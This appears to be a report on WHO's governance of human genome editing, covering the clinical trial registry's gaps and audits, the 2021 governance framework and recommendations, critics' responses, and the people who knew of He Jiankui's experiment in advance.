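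The Committee hoped that funders would close some of the gaps by requiring the researchers they paid to register, according to New (2019) in *WHO Human Gene Editing Expert Group*. It also declared that failing to register relevant work was "a fundamental violation of the principle of responsible stewardship of science", a phrase that still appears on *Human Genome Editing Registry*, WHO's page for the Committee's registry work. The declaration carries no penalty. Hong (2019) pointed out at the time, in *Establishing Standards for Gene Editing*, that journals and funders have no leverage over a privately funded scientist who does not want to publish.

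That description fits a clinic selling treatments to patients better than it fits most scientists. University laboratories and drug companies have reason to register anyway, because they need publications or a regulator's approval. The Registry records their work fairly well, and they were never the Committee's main worry.

Some lawful editing also leaves no record. In February 2025 doctors gave an infant with a severe metabolic disease a base-editing treatment designed for his own mutation. The FDA had authorised it under its expanded access rules, which allow a patient to receive an experimental treatment outside a trial. Li and Li note that this route creates no registry entry, so a registry of trials does not include one of the best-known uses of genome editing in the past few years.

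### The pilot and the second phase

The Committee agreed to the first phase of the registry at its second meeting, in late August 2019. RAPS's *WHO launches registry for gene editing studies* reported at the launch that the registry would cover both somatic and heritable trials. WHO explained that listing a trial did not mean endorsing it. This was a delicate point because a month earlier the Director-General had told regulators to refuse any heritable trial.

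The registry covers a wide range of editing tools, including base editing, prime editing (which writes short new sequences into the DNA), mitochondrial DNA editing, and epigenetic editing (which changes how active a gene is without changing its sequence). It does not cover laboratory research, because ICTRP holds only clinical trials.

A second phase was meant to cover laboratory research. It would list studies that edited human embryos, and studies that edited eggs, sperm or the cells that give rise to them only if the researchers meant to make embryos with the results, even if they planned no pregnancy. Funders and journals could have asked for registration here too, since embryo researchers also need grants and publications.

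The second phase had not opened by mid-2026. In May 2026, WHO's *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry*, the page through which the public reaches the list, still described that phase in the future tense and called the first phase a pilot, although it had been running for almost seven years.

In the recommendations that WHO published in 2021, the Committee no longer asked WHO to extend its own list to embryo research, but to support scientists in developing an additional registry. The practical reason is clear enough, since the national registries that feed ICTRP do not accept laboratory studies, and a filter would have found none there. A task that WHO had given itself in 2019 now depended on volunteers and on finding a host organisation, which nobody had named.

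This is a serious gap, because the first signs of a plan for heritable editing would appear in embryo research. He Jiankui told a scientific meeting in 2017 about experiments on mice, monkeys and more than 300 human embryos, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018). An embryo registry could have listed that work a year before the twins were born. The listing might not have changed anything, because the talk was on YouTube and specialists already knew what he was doing in the laboratory. But no person or office had the job of asking what he intended to do next.

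### The 2022 audit

Outside auditors carried out the most thorough examination of the Registry's contents. On 12 November 2020 they downloaded every record the Registry returned and added the trials listed in two published reviews, which gave them 122 records. They read each one and excluded 41, about a third, which were of no use for counting genome editing trials. Some described laboratory studies, some used CRISPR only to diagnose disease, some did not involve editing, and some duplicated a trial registered elsewhere.

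Of the 81 trials that remained, the auditors had found 13 only in the two published reviews. Together the reviews listed 60 of the 81, so the Registry had missed about 22% of those 60. Both errors WHO had warned of in January 2020 had turned out to be common, and the auditors concluded that the Registry's search tools might be neither sensitive nor specific enough.

In 72 of the 81 trials on record, doctors edited cells in the laboratory and returned them to a patient. In the other nine, they delivered the editor directly into the body. Nearly half of the trials took place in China. Cancer was the most common target, and 37 trials tested CAR T cells, which are immune cells altered to recognise a tumour.

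Many sponsors had left out things that an ethics official or a patient would want to know:

- Only 13 of the 81 records gave the number or date of an ethics approval.
- 33 did not identify the editing tool.
- 65 did not explain how the editor would reach the cells.
- 25 named no investigator.

In most cases, a reader of the Registry could not tell whether an ethics committee had approved a trial. A missing ethics number does not prove that approval was never given, since some registries do not ask for one.

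The audit's most encouraging finding was that sponsors had registered 55 of the trials, or 68%, before they began, well above the 42% that an earlier study found among 10,500 randomised trials in all fields of medicine. Early registration matters because outsiders can object to a trial only if they hear of it before it starts. Even so, sponsors registered almost a third of these trials late, though they were testing treatments whose risks nobody could yet predict well.

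By May 2021, only three trials had posted results in a registry, 28 to 46 months after completing their main measurements, and twelve had published in a journal. Most of the others had not finished, which explains much of the lack of results, but 21 trials in ClinicalTrials.gov had passed their stated completion date without posting any.

Only one trial had results in both a registry and a journal, and the two accounts disagreed about deaths. It was the first human test of immune cells edited with CRISPR to attack lung cancer. The registry entry recorded no deaths, so anyone who read only that would have believed that every patient survived. The journal article reported that 11 of the 12 patients had died as their tumours progressed. As far as the article shows, they died of the cancer, which was already advanced when they joined.

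### Later counts and why they differ

Researchers have since counted genome editing trials several times, and their totals seem to contradict one another. *Current trends of clinical trials involving CRISPR/Cas systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 84 trials from several registries. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (Borham, Elgarhy and colleagues, 2026), a review of policy options for Africa, reports 93 studies since 2015, 48 of them from 2021 or later. Li and Li counted 148.

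| Count | Where they looked | Date | Records found | Records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 audit | The Registry and two published reviews | November 2020 | 122 | 81 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ClinicalTrials.gov, ICTRP and registries approved by journal editors, for CRISPR only | 2023 | 105 | 84 |
| Borham and colleagues | WHO's trial search portal, for text mentioning gene editing | November 2025 | 93 | No screening reported |
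| Li and Li | ClinicalTrials.gov only, in the field describing the treatment | September 2026 | 212 | 148 |

Part of the difference comes from what each team counted as a genome editing trial. Zhang and colleagues left out ZFN and TALEN trials but kept 20 studies that used CRISPR to diagnose or study a disease. Li and Li included every editing tool but required that someone receive an edited treatment. They rejected 64 records, 25 because nobody was testing a treatment and ten because the sponsor had withdrawn the trial before enrolling anyone. The count also depends on the search field. The same words returned 212 records when Li and Li searched only the descriptions of treatments, and 285 when they searched whole records.

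The figure of 93 is almost certainly too low. If 48 of the studies date from 2021 or later, only 45 date from the six years before, yet the auditors had confirmed 68 genuine trials from the Registry by November 2020. A few of those began before 2015, but too few to explain the whole gap. Borham and colleagues say they counted trials that had "flagged gene editing" in the submitted text, and such a search would miss a record that mentioned only CRISPR or a product name.

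These studies therefore don't show how many trials the Registry holds, and WHO's page links to a live search but gives no total. Two teams checked their records one by one, so their counts are the most useful to compare. The audit found 68 trials in ClinicalTrials.gov in late 2020, and Li and Li found 148 there in September 2026. Their rules differed slightly, but the number of trials has probably doubled, and a complete worldwide list today would include more than 148.

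Reporting of results has improved little. Ten of the 148 trials had posted results by September 2026. Of the 23 that had been complete for more than a year, five had posted results, though Li and Li warn that this group is too small to support a judgement on the field.

The census also turned up an entry that shows the value of registration when sponsors do it properly. In March 2025, a Chinese team registered a trial to treat a single patient with a rare developmental disorder. The entry now records that the trial stopped because the participant died, which no journal would have obliged the team to publish.

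### He Jiankui's entry in the Chinese registry

He Jiankui's trial has the registry number ChiCTR1800019378. *China Gene-Editing Scientist's Project Rejected For WHO Database* (Wei, 2018) reports that the application was posted on the Chinese registry's website on 8 November 2018. The trial's stated start date was 7 March 2017, so the entry came 20 months late, after the twins had been born. The registry's rules required He Jiankui to register before recruiting the first couple.

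Caixin Global's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018) reports that on the same day, 8 November, the registry's staff told the applicants that the trial did not meet the requirements and asked about its ethics review, consent process, design, conduct and funding. These questions touched on most of what investigators later found to be wrong. The team had not answered them by 28 November. Two days later the registry rejected the application because the applicants could not supply the participants' data for review.

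Meanwhile, the entry had been public for 17 days when MIT Technology Review found it and broke the story. Neither Wei nor Caixin Global mentions any warning from the registry to the health authorities in that time. The registry's documents set out a plan to edit embryos and transfer them to women, and included genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks. When the magazine showed them to Fyodor Urnov, he could tell from the documents alone that the team meant to produce a human being with altered genes.

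The exposure also depended on the Chinese registry displaying the entry before its staff had finished checking it. Wei explains that the registry usually passes a trial to WHO's platform once the application succeeds, but this application never did. A stricter registry would have held the entry back until it was complete, and the reporter would not have seen it.

He Jiankui registered to satisfy *Nature*. Someone who wanted only to produce edited children, or to sell the service, would have had no reason to register. He Jiankui himself could put off the risk of discovery until the pregnancy was over by choosing when to apply. BioCentury's *Trial registry shows He targeting PCSK9 in human embryos* describes a second late entry of his, for editing a different gene. Registries are therefore poor at preventing deliberate violations, though they can help to expose people who want recognition for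 them. The Committee acknowledged in 2021 that publicity would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists, according to Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021).

### Clinics that register to look legitimate

The Committee also worried that clinics would use the registry to make unproven treatments look legitimate. It wrote that in stem cell medicine, unscrupulous entrepreneurs and clinics had deliberately registered procedures they planned to sell, presenting them as properly approved trials. The procedures had little or no scientific justification and no laboratory evidence behind them, and there was little sign that anyone would ever carry out a trial. A clinic could still use its entry to attract customers, because a listing in an official registry looks like approval to a patient with a serious illness and few options.

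A registry that publishes everything it receives, as WHO's does, is open to this trick. Its filter searches for keywords, so a clinic that writes "CRISPR" in its entry will appear alongside hospitals and drug companies. The WHO name may make matters worse. WHO states that it does not endorse the trials and is not responsible for the accuracy of the records. This disclaimer protects WHO legally but does little to help a patient who never reads it.

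WHO cannot simply solve this by listing fewer trials, because the Registry exists to show what is happening, including what should not be. Regulators need to see every entry, including those from dubious clinics, while patients need to know which entries to distrust. The Committee's answer was to keep the list open and have somebody judge the entries, which would turn the Registry from a search tool into an institution whose staff assess trials.

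### The five repairs

The third of the Committee's nine recommendations in 2021 therefore asked WHO for five changes, including admitting a somatic trial to the Registry only after a research ethics committee had approved it. WHO does not control the forms that sponsors fill in, so the Committee also wanted national registries to ask sponsors for proof of approval. In May 2026 WHO's page on the Registry did not mention an ethics approval requirement, and the Registry still listed whatever the filter drew from ICTRP.

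This fix would have worked well against clinics that never seek approval, but poorly against anyone prepared to forge it, as He Jiankui's team did. It could also have hidden some of the worst cases, since a strict registry would have left He's trial off its list if the forgery had come to light. The Committee seems to have seen this problem, because it also proposed an assessment mechanism that would publicly identify trials that failed to meet the criteria for inclusion. WHO would have developed the criteria, starting from its existing standards for trial registries. In 2026 the registry's page showed no such warnings, only the general disclaimer.

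The Committee also wanted national registries to adopt a standard keyword, such as "human genome editing", that sponsors would attach to every relevant trial. This was the easiest of the five changes and would have fixed many of the filter's errors. WHO could only request it, since each registry designs its own forms. In September 2026, Li and Li still needed ten search terms to find the trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, and even then came across an edited product whose record contained none of them. Sponsors there either use no common keyword or use it inconsistently.

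The Committee's proposal for a separate registry of embryo research had, as of mid-2026, led to nothing that WHO's pages record.

The remaining proposal was a small expert committee to oversee the Registry. Its members would update the search terms, draw up standards for genome editing trials, flag any trials that caused concern, and act as a kind of peer-review panel. The Committee thought the arrangement might serve as a model for other emerging technologies. WHO said it would act on this one. European Pharmaceutical Review's *WHO publishes recommendations on human genome editing* reported in July 2021 that WHO would convene a small expert committee to consider the Registry's next steps, including better monitoring of worrying trials. Five years later, WHO's pages on the Registry named no such group and cited only decisions that the original Committee had made in 2019. WHO may have convened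 experts without saying so there, but the Registry did not yet include the changes they were supposed to consider.

The workload was probably not the obstacle. Two researchers, Li and Li, checked all 212 of their records twice, once with fixed rules and once with a language model that had to quote the evidence for each decision. The checks agreed on whether a record belonged in the census 87% of the time, and the researchers read the entries to settle the other 27 cases. Deciding whether a trial is unethical is harder than deciding whether it involves editing, and a clinic that WHO singled out might well complain or sue. Still, a small paid staff could handle a few hundred records.

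## The 2021 framework and its nine recommendations

The changes to the Registry were the third of nine recommendations in the Committee's final reports, which WHO published on 12 July 2021. The Committee addressed all nine to WHO. It wrote a longer text, *Human genome editing: a framework for governance* (the Framework), for anyone who has to build or repair oversight, whether in a hospital, a ministry or an international body. Neither text is binding, and both carry a notice that they contain the Committee's views, not necessarily WHO's decisions or policies.

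Outsiders can more easily check whether the recommendations are followed than whether the Framework is used, because each recommendation gives a task to WHO, its Director-General or one of its departments. The Framework is a collection of values, questions and tools that governments can choose from and use without telling anyone.

### How the Committee wrote the texts

The Committee twice asked the public to comment on the Framework. WHO's summary reports 325 responses from 32 countries in January and February 2020, and 69 from 23 countries in July and August. Organisations sent only 45 of the first-round responses, and a third of those organisations were American. Burkina Faso was among the countries with the highest response rates in the second round, perhaps because one of the Committee's members worked at a university there.

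The Committee also held two topic meetings in person and 15 online, with contributions from 71 groups. In Cape Town in February 2020, it consulted doctors, bioethicists and patient advocates, most of whom worked in Africa, about sickle cell disease. That spring and summer, it held webinars on the views of Indigenous peoples, religious scholars and biohackers (amateurs who experiment with biology outside institutions).

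COVID-19 then slowed the work, causing delays that WHO describes as unavoidable. The Committee's third full meeting had ended on 26 February 2020, two weeks before WHO declared a pandemic. The Committee warned that WHO would have little attention or money to spare for genome editing while the world recovered from the pandemic.

### The values

The Framework begins with the state of the law, using a survey of 106 countries that Baylis and three colleagues published in 2020. They found relevant documents in 96 countries, none of which permitted heritable editing, the procedure He Jiankui had carried out. Seventy prohibited it, five prohibited it with exceptions, three had unclear rules and 18 had no relevant provision. Far fewer had rules on germline editing in the laboratory, the embryo research that comes before heritable editing. Eleven countries permitted it, 19 prohibited it, four prohibited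 it with exceptions, six had unclear rules and 56 had no relevant provision.

The Committee then set out 13 values. Four of them concern how people should decide:

- openness, transparency, honesty and accountability
- responsible regulatory stewardship
- responsible stewardship of science
- responsible stewardship of research resources

The other nine concern what they decide: caution, inclusiveness, solidarity, fairness, respect for persons, non-discrimination, equal moral worth, social justice and global health justice. The Committee attached a commitment to each value. Caution, for example, requires particular care in the first human trials, and still more with heritable editing, which could harm children and later generations. Global health justice includes fair access to treatments for people in poorer countries and protection from exploitation.

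Some of these commitments conflict. Respect for persons covers the wishes of competent adults about their reproductive options, so a couple who want an edited child could cite it. An official who wants to refuse them could cite caution, or equal moral worth, which protects the interests of future generations and people with disabilities. The Committee did not rank the commitments, so governments must choose between them. It advised governments to consider how they would manage a lack of consensus.

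### The questions for each kind of editing

The Committee wrote 29 general questions for policymakers. Seventeen cover the basic design of a policy, five cover the public's role and seven cover relations with other countries. The most important question is whether a country should ban every use of the technology until a regulator approves it, or allow every use until a regulator prohibits it. The Committee did not choose between these defaults.

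Further questions deal with particular kinds of editing, and most sets start with whether the country will permit the activity. If the country prohibits it, officials have to set penalties, decide how to detect violations, and consider whether a researcher could do the same work abroad. If the country permits it, they have to check that existing rules cover the activity and that somebody is competent to review the proposals.

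Cost is much of the difficulty with somatic editing. Some of the first licensed treatments cost more than $500,000 per patient, and only a small number of centres, mostly in rich countries, can edit cells outside the body. The Committee also feared that publicity about precise new tools would persuade patients that editing is simple and safe. That had happened with stem cells, when hundreds of unregulated clinics opened around the world.

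Doctors may one day edit the body cells of a fetus in the womb. Officials would have to decide how much risk to the fetus and the pregnant woman is acceptable, and whether the timing of the procedure could leave her unable to end the pregnancy. For heritable editing, they would have to ask whether anyone could follow the health of the children, and possibly of their descendants.

Epigenetic changes, which do not alter the DNA sequence, are usually temporary and seldom heritable, but they can be hard to detect and their effects may last longer than the changes themselves. Regulators therefore need to know how long to monitor a patient. The final set of questions concerns enhancement, the use of editing to improve healthy traits. The main difficulty is deciding where treatment ends and enhancement begins, and the Committee noted that a change made to help astronauts withstand radiation could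 also have military uses.

### The tools

The Framework's summary refers to 12 sets of tools, but the chapter on them has 13 headings. The Committee defined governance broadly enough to include insurers' decisions about what to cover and universities' decisions about what to teach.

| Tool | How it works | Example or limit given by the Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties, laws and regulations | States permit or forbid an act and set penalties | Canada forbids knowingly making a genetic change that descendants could inherit |
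| Court rulings | Judges apply existing law to new acts | Malpractice cases can set a standard of care that insurers then reinforce |
| Ministerial decrees | A ministry announces how it reads the rules | Russia did this in 2019, but careless official enthusiasm can encourage premature experiments |
| Funding conditions | Funders attach rules to their grants | One large funder can steer a country's research, but refusing money can drive work into private firms |
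| Moratoria | Researchers or states stop an activity for a time | A moratorium works better with stated reasons, and with milestones or an expiry date |
| Accreditation, registration and licensing | Authorities control who may edit, and where | Britain's fertility regulator approves both staff and premises |
| Science and medicine societies | Experts study a technology and develop norms | The academies held the summits of 2015 and 2018 |
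| Patents and licences | A patent's owner refuses to license certain uses | One applicant sought a patent on a human-chimpanzee hybrid so that nobody could make one |
| Professional self-regulation | Colleagues censure those who break the norms | Professionals may protect each other |
| Public advocacy | Patients and campaigners press for changes | Some groups take money from those who pursue the research |
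| Research ethics review | A committee judges a study before it starts | Local committees may lack expertise in so new a field |
| Journals and conferences | Editors demand proof that authors followed the rules | Researchers can publish by press release or on a preprint server instead |
| Education and training | Universities teach the rules and the reasons for them | The content and depth of ethics teaching vary widely |

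The Committee wrote that a moratorium is more useful if its authors explain their reasons and either list the milestones for lifting it or set an expiry date, so that a temporary measure does not become permanent because nobody has the authority to end it. The Director-General's July 2019 advice, which the Committee wanted him to repeat, does not meet that standard.

Few of the tools carry a legal penalty. The others depend on the researcher wanting something, such as a grant, a publication, colleagues' respect or affordable insurance, so they are weak against someone who wants none of these.

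### The clinic that sells edited babies

The Committee tested the Framework on seven hypothetical cases. Three are clinical trials, for sickle cell disease, Huntington disease and cystic fibrosis treated in the womb. Two others involve a clinic that sells unproven somatic treatments online and athletes who want stronger muscles. In the remaining two, a maverick researcher announces a plan to alter children's appearance, and a clinic sells heritable editing.

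That last clinic offers editing after IVF and genetic testing of embryos. It has deliberately set up in a country with minimal rules and advertises internationally. The Committee considered this scenario realistic because some fertility businesses had already sold risky procedures and evaded the law in their own countries. It assigned law, accreditation, public debate and training to the case. Each can be used at a different point in the clinic's business.

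The clinic first needs staff. Countries that prohibit heritable editing can teach future embryologists and doctors the reasons for the ban, which the Committee hoped would reduce the number of trained people willing to work at such a clinic. Education works slowly, and a clinic needs only a few specialists.

When the clinic opens, it will probably describe editing as an advanced fertility service so that officials treat it like ordinary IVF. The host country could pass a law to stop it, but the clinic chose that country because it had few laws on such procedures. The Committee wanted the host government to consider whether it welcomes foreigners who come for these procedures, and what its own people gain. The clinic might take scarce medical staff to serve wealthy visitors, and recruit local women to provide eggs or carry the pregnancies. These are good reasons for a government to act, but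 it may prefer to keep the income from the clinic.

When the clinic advertises, accreditation can help, because a clinic without a recognised certificate has less credibility and accredited competitors can report it to regulators. Two tools from the Committee's case of the somatic clinic would also fit here. Technology companies can remove false medical claims, and courts can punish deceptive advertising. These measures may deter a careful patient, but they will do less to deter a couple who already know that no reputable clinic will edit their embryos.

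Next, people cross a border, and the Committee asked whether the home countries of travelling doctors have rules against doing abroad what they forbid at home. Those countries are probably the strongest point of control, because they may have working courts and can threaten a doctor's licence. The Committee's list for this case leaves out the Framework's question about rules for residents who travel to receive editing. It also leaves out the general question that fits the clinic best, which is how a country with little oversight can keep clinics from marketing dangerous procedures.

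The four tools are of little use once a woman is pregnant or a child is born. Elsewhere in the Framework, the Committee recommended planning for penalties, ways to report violations and long-term medical follow-up, all of which would be relevant at that stage. For clinics that do somatic gene editing, it suggested a whistleblowing mechanism with an appeals process to prevent misuse.

Closing the clinic would require a law, which the host government would have to pass and enforce. In the somatic case, the Committee admitted that investigating a clinic may cost a government far more than the penalties seem to justify, so poorer countries may spend their money elsewhere. It thought a harmonised global system would be ideal but perhaps impractical.

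### The nine recommendations

The companion text, which WHO published as *Human Genome Editing: recommendations* (the Recommendations), covers nine areas:

1. **Leadership.** The Director-General should speak publicly on the ethics of editing. He should at least repeat his advice of July 2019, and should also address access to somatic treatments.
2. **International collaboration.** WHO should develop a continuing international process with bodies such as UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Meanwhile it should convene regulators and hold meetings in all six of its regions.
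3. **Registries.** WHO should make the five changes to the Registry.
4. **Research and medical travel.** The Director-General should state that editing research belongs only in places with a policy and oversight.
5. **Wrongdoing.** WHO should lead the creation of a confidential reporting channel.
6. **Intellectual property.** WHO should bring patent holders together to discuss ethical licensing, and encourage them to make treatments accessible.
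7. **Education, engagement and empowerment.** The Director-General should ask the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group on frontier technologies. WHO should find ways to include under-represented groups in decisions.
8. **Values.** WHO should adopt one set of ethical values for all its expert committees.
9. **Review.** WHO should start reviewing progress within three years.

Most of these tasks involve making statements, holding meetings or coordinating others, which suits an organisation that cannot give orders to its members. The Committee argued that statements can work. Besides Russia's response in 2019, it cited a January 2021 speech in which Tedros warned of a "catastrophic moral failure" over access to COVID-19 vaccines. It said the speech seemed to have sped up deliveries to poorer countries. The heads of other international organisations joined his call, but the Committee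 gave no figures on deliveries, so this is weak evidence for its strategy.

### Research only where there is oversight

The fourth recommendation contains the firmest rule in either text. The Committee wanted the Director-General to declare that somatic and germline editing research should take place only in jurisdictions that have a policy on human genome editing and a way to oversee the research.

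The rule targets "ethics dumping", in which a researcher or company takes a study to a country with weak oversight to avoid the standards at home. The Committee called this particularly inexcusable when most of the benefit will go to residents of better-regulated countries. It studied the problem at a meeting in Singapore in 2019, and in Cape Town it heard from the San Council of South Africa. The San, an Indigenous people of southern Africa, have their own code of research ethics for visiting scientists.

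The Committee accepted that researchers often have good reasons to work abroad, such as studying a disease where it is most common. Patients also have good reasons to travel, including long waiting lists, high prices and religious prohibitions on established treatments at home. The Committee objected to choosing a place because nobody there would check. Regulators would find that motive hard to prove, so the Committee's rule sensibly depends on whether the country has a policy and oversight, which they can see.

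The rule would have affected far more than poor countries. If the Director-General had applied it strictly to germline research in 2021, it would have excluded the 56 surveyed countries with no relevant provision, 29 of them in WHO's European region. It would not have excluded China in 2018 or Russia in 2019, because both had rules and authorities of some kind. The rule deals with researchers who move to avoid oversight, but He Jiankui did not move; he deceived his overseers.

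A ban on trials in countries without a policy protects people from exploitation, but it may also keep patients out of research on their own disease, which could be its most serious drawback. Sickle cell disease is most common in West Africa, and the Committee's first hypothetical case is a trial there of a treatment that only rich countries could initially afford. The Committee said WHO and UNESCO should help countries without a policy write one, and that those countries could meanwhile borrow regulatory capacity from their neighbours or from international organisations.

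Two of the Committee's members, Baylis and the University of Cape Town bioethicist Jantina de Vries, would go further. De Vries and Baylis (2021) defended the reports in *Equity and access need to be at the forefront of innovation* on the day the reports appeared, and wrote that a country should host a somatic trial only if it has robust ethics oversight and the developers are likely to sell the treatment there. At current prices, the second condition would rule out many of the countries with the most sickle cell disease. It would prevent companies from testing a treatment on people who will never be able to buy it, but it could also slow the growth of local expertise, which the Committee wanted as well. The Framework leaves this choice open. It mentions as an alternative that researchers could run the trial among people with the disease in a rich country and bring the treatment to West Africa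 once it is affordable.

### Patents as a means of control

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited period. The inventor can license others to use it, on conditions the inventor sets. Ethical licensing means using those conditions to forbid uses the inventor considers unethical. Universities and companies hold patents on CRISPR tools, so they could in principle refuse permission for heritable editing wherever their patents are valid.

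At least one patent holder already used its licensing terms to restrict heritable editing. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, held important CRISPR patents. In the terms on its website, as the Committee read them in 2021, the institute wrote that "we do not license the technology for clinical use of human germline editing". It also required any clinical use to comply with all laws and regulations. A company could not have got the licence it needed to sell heritable editing in a country where the institute's patents applied.

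There was some precedent for this. In the 1990s, the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which owned patents on human embryonic stem cells, consulted people on whether its licences should forbid attempts at human cloning. Licence conditions are quicker than legislation because one patent owner can set a rule for every country that recognises the patent, while laws usually have to be passed country by country.

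The Committee found several limits to controlling gene editing through patents. Patents are territorial, so a clinic could move to a country where the tool has no protection, as in ethics dumping. They also tend to affect commercial products more than research. The Committee saw this as an advantage, because scientists could keep studying embryos while the patent owner blocked sales. But it makes licence conditions poorly suited to stopping an experimenter like He Jiankui, who presented his work as a trial. A patent owner has to find out about a violation and go to court over it, and He Jiankui kept his work secret until after the births.

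The Committee also objected that patents give control to a few unelected people. An owner who refuses to license heritable editing may later change the policy. The same exclusive right that lets an owner forbid unethical uses also lets it charge high prices and keep out cheaper competitors. The Committee wanted owners to enforce their patents strictly against heritable editing but be generous with somatic treatments in poor countries, for example by charging less for licences there. It acknowledged that owners might refuse to limit the use of their inventions.

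The WHO expert committee concluded that patents alone were insufficient but could support other measures. It cautiously recommended that WHO convene patent holders, industry bodies and trade organisations to explore ethical licensing. It did not ask WHO to draft a model clause, although the Broad Institute's licensing sentence could have served as a first version.

### The permanent body the Committee did not propose

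The Committee expected many of its tasks to continue after it disbanded, because the technology would keep changing. It therefore considered whether to propose a permanent international body for human genome editing, and it looked at three models:

- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists assess climate research for governments
- UNESCO's work on ethics, which relies on a standing committee of bioethicists
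- a working party of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, where officials compare their policies on biotechnology and other new technologies

The Committee found strengths and weaknesses in all three models but did not publish those findings. It said it did not propose a new body because each model would have needed considerably more money than the world was then spending on the international governance of genome editing. Its benchmark for that spending was its own budget and that of the academies' International Commission.

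This reason is realistic but rather weak. The benchmark was two temporary committees, so almost any permanent organisation would have looked expensive. The Committee gave no cost estimate for any of the models, so governments could not judge from its report whether they could afford a small secretariat.

The uncertainty about scope was a better reason to wait. Scientists also use genome editing on crops, livestock and industrial microbes, and some of that work affects human health. A body limited to human cells would miss that work, while one that covered every emerging technology would go far beyond WHO's mandate. The Committee also thought that no institution could be solely responsible for the field and that a new one might duplicate existing work.

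The Committee settled on a continuing "process" that WHO would develop with UNESCO and others, in which countries would share their policies, look for agreement and explore common standards. The request for a UN working group on frontier technologies dealt with the broader scope. Both proposals avoided the cost of a new organisation, but they also meant that no one would be responsible for genome editing full time once the Committee's work ended.

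### What the critics said

Several specialists welcomed the texts. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the WHO’s newly published recommendations and governance framework*, the embryo researcher Kathy Niakan called the Framework practical. Sarah Norcross, who runs a British charity for people affected by infertility and genetic conditions, found the imagined cases especially helpful. Most of the criticism concerned heritable editing, enforcement and fairness between rich and poor countries.

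Campaigners thought the Committee had been too permissive on heritable editing. *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing*, a review on the Center for Genetics and Society's blog, Biopolitical Times, criticized the Framework for concentrating on how to approach the ethical questions instead of answering them, and repeated the campaigners' complaint that the Committee had not endorsed a moratorium. The omission looked odd beside Lovell-Badge's remark to reporters at the launch about heritable editing: "No-one in their right mind at the moment, should contemplate doing it". The British group Stop Designer Babies wanted a worldwide ban on human genetic engineering and rejected "governance" altogether.

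The Committee could reply that it had asked the Director-General to repeat his advice against heritable editing, and that it had to write a guide for countries with very different laws and religions. Even so, the critics had a point about the presentation. The Framework's first question on heritable editing is whether a country will permit it, as though this were undecided, although 70 of the 96 countries had prohibited it and WHO had advised all regulators to refuse it for the time being. *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* (Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the main expert reports, including WHO's, and concluded that they tended to give cautious support in principle to heritable editing in the future.

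Others questioned the Committee from the opposite side. Julian Hitchcock, a lawyer specialising in genome-editing regulation, wondered whether an international organisation could take ethical positions on heritable editing that reflect the full range of views. He added that some might see no need for a special framework for somatic editing, since regulators already treat it as gene therapy. The Committee had often heard that objection during its work, and answered that the Director-General had asked it to cover somatic editing too.

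The lack of enforcement is a harder criticism to answer. Hitchcock pointed out that WHO has no power to make international law on the subject and that the texts would not change British law, which already forbade heritable editing. Biopolitical Times observed that the academies had left the public debate to WHO, which had left the legal work to national governments. According to Nicol and colleagues, by 2023 there had been little discussion of how a government should turn the advice into policy.

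One reply is that countries are more likely to adopt a looser text. The Conversation (2023) described the Framework as "not overly prescriptive" and adaptable to any jurisdiction, and reported that Uganda planned a pilot that year. Hitchcock suggested that the Director-General's endorsement could establish norms that countries later write into their own laws. Both outcomes are plausible, but they depend on governments choosing to act, and the Framework's proposed measures of success put little pressure on them to do so. These measures include the number of meetings held and the levels of concern and satisfaction that people express in the media, though the Committee also suggested tracking cases of unethical editing and whether countries clarify or revise their laws.

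Critics of the wider debate doubted that any such framework could overcome rich countries' advantages. The moderator of a discussion reported in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Equity, Sovereignty, and Racial Justice* argued that prominent conversations about editing still excluded questions of racial justice and Indigenous sovereignty. On this view, equity means a say in what scientists develop as well as access to the results. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, wrote after the third international summit in 2023 that economic, strategic and geopolitical interests still shaped innovation despite many governance initiatives. It added that the "human genome" in research was still largely that of the Global North.

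De Vries and Baylis pointed out that many of the Framework's values, including solidarity and global health justice, were missing from earlier international reports. The Committee had members from Burkina Faso, Kenya, South Africa, India and Panama, and it consulted Indigenous representatives directly. It also admitted that most of the debate took place in a few languages and on digital platforms.

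The defence is convincing on the Committee's aims and working methods, but less so on its tools, many of which assume that a country has strong courts, journals, insurers and medical societies. The Committee advised countries without them to strengthen regulation in general before writing special rules for genome editing. This advice is sound but expensive to follow. On treatment prices, the Committee could only ask WHO to encourage patent holders and companies to help. The problem remained in 2023, when the organisers of that year's summit called the cost of somatic gene therapies "unsustainable".

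## The proposed channel for reporting wrongdoing

The Committee's fifth recommendation responded to the silence around He Jiankui's experiment. Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for him, counted about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing before November 2018, none of whom made it public. Ferrell called them the "circle of trust", and *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) describes what many of them knew and did. The count comes from one insider and includes people who only suspected, but emails and interviews support the main cases.

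### Who knew

Much of the circle formed around Direct Genomics, a DNA-sequencing company that He Jiankui had started in Shenzhen. He told several of the company's advisers about the embryo work, though the company had no part in it.

| Person | Link to He Jiankui | What he learned | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake | Former supervisor at Stanford | The plan, early on; the pregnancy, in April 2018 | Advised against it, then urged him to get proper approval. Congratulated him on the pregnancy. |
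| Bill Efcavitch | Adviser to Direct Genomics | The plan, early on; the pregnancy, in April 2018 | Warned him about the risk to his career and privately hoped the experiment would fail |
| Steve Lombardi | Consultant who looked for investors | The plan, in August 2017 | Told him to deal with the ethics, and sounded out investors for a gene-editing company |
| Matthew Porteus | Stanford doctor, co-author of the US academies' 2017 report | The plan, in January 2018 | Argued against it for half an hour or more and assumed he had succeeded |
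| William Hurlbut | Stanford bioethicist | That he wanted to do it | Tried over several conversations to slow him down |
| Craig Mello | Nobel laureate, adviser to Direct Genomics | The pregnancy, in April 2018 | Objected by email and asked to hear no more |

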